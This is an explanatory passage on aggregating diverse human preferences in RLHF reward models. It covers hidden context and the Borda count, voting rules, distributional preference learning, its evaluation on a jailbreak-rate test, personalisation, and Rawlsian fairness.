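Combining many people's preferences raises a similar question to combining those of one person's successive selves. Developers often train a single reward model on comparisons from a large group. The model receives the responses but not who judged them or by what standard. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context and prove that standard training combines the judgements using the Borda count, a voting rule.

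The rule scores each response by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each response to each rival, and the scores that the Bradley-Terry model learns if every pair appears equally often:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
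| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to B, but the learned reward ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the responses by total wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

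B may be a reasonable winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, though critics complain that these can be bland. Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel. If the majority values A at 10 and B at 9, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 10, then B has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. But if the majority values B at 1 instead of 9, and the minority values A at 9 instead of 0, then A has the higher average, 9.6 against 4.6. People's choices between A and B are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

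Learning from majority preferences can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. In a hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

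The result also depends on which responses people compare. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40, even though nobody ranks C first. If the developer keeps C but never asks people to compare it with A, A also comes first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about missing pairs. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the learned rewards. One remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide what counts as close.

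People may also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who want A claimed to rank B last, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

However, developers often record only the majority's answer to each comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats, so A would win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Keeping only the majority's answer may look like routine data cleaning, but it can decide whose preference prevails.

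### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ of a − μ of b) / √(σ² of a + σ² of b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. A large σ suggests that something missing from the data, such as the judge's identity, strongly affects how people rate the response. Unlike the uncertainty that an ensemble tries to measure, this spread may not shrink with more data, because it represents disagreement rather than ignorance.

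The method was tested on a data set in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which criterion each person had used. The method detected the mixture. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data.

They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

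| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (categorical), average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categorical), cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of scores instead of assuming a normal distribution. The cautious score is the first percentile of that distribution, so a response scores low if it is very bad by either standard. The improvement came from this caution, because using the average score did worse than ordinary training. The test measured only how reward models rank responses, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The hidden context was also just which of two instructions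 the judges received, which is a simpler disagreement than a conflict of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Whose values count

One answer is to choose the voting rule deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) have since shown in *Differential Voting* that changing the training loss can make a reward model follow other voting rules.

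The main objection is that every rule has drawbacks, so choosing one is a value judgement. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One alternative to the Borda count is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival in a popular vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning's worst-case loss of average welfare is as small as possible given the data. When people's choices are fairly consistent, the worst case under RLHF is at least twice as bad. But in the example above, Nash learning would always produce A, which 40% of people rank last.

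*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Its main example, random dictatorship, follows the preference of one person chosen at random, so if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, it would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%. Even a good voting rule can fail once a reward model has to generalise. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank a response above an alternative that every judge preferred.

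Better data would help with some of this. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The choice of judges also matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a model trained on the preferences of a representative panel beat one trained on the full pool of volunteers in about 61% of comparisons, according to scores fitted to 15,000 rankings.

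A second answer is to learn a separate reward model for each person instead of combining preferences. One person rarely provides enough data, so these methods usually describe each user as a mixture of a few shared reward functions and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. This suits matters of taste, but not shared decisions such as which of two patients receives a kidney. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A model that learned Bob's preferences after his conversion would give him more content that matches them. Evidence on the effects of personalisation is still limited. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and considered it more useful, but this happened in all of the study's groups, so it does not show that personalisation was the cause.

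Gabriel favours a third approach, which is to look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. Because he doubts that people already agree on enough to supply these principles, he considers the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Behind the veil, someone who might turn out to need a Pell Grant would probably want the chatbot to mention the grant.

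This is hard to apply to specific decisions. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would choose different principles for different technologies, though some principles might apply widely. Someone who did not know whether they belonged to the 60% or the 40% would still need to know how strongly each group felt, which the pooled comparisons do not show. They would choose B if the minority hated A and the majority hardly minded B, but A if these feelings were reversed.
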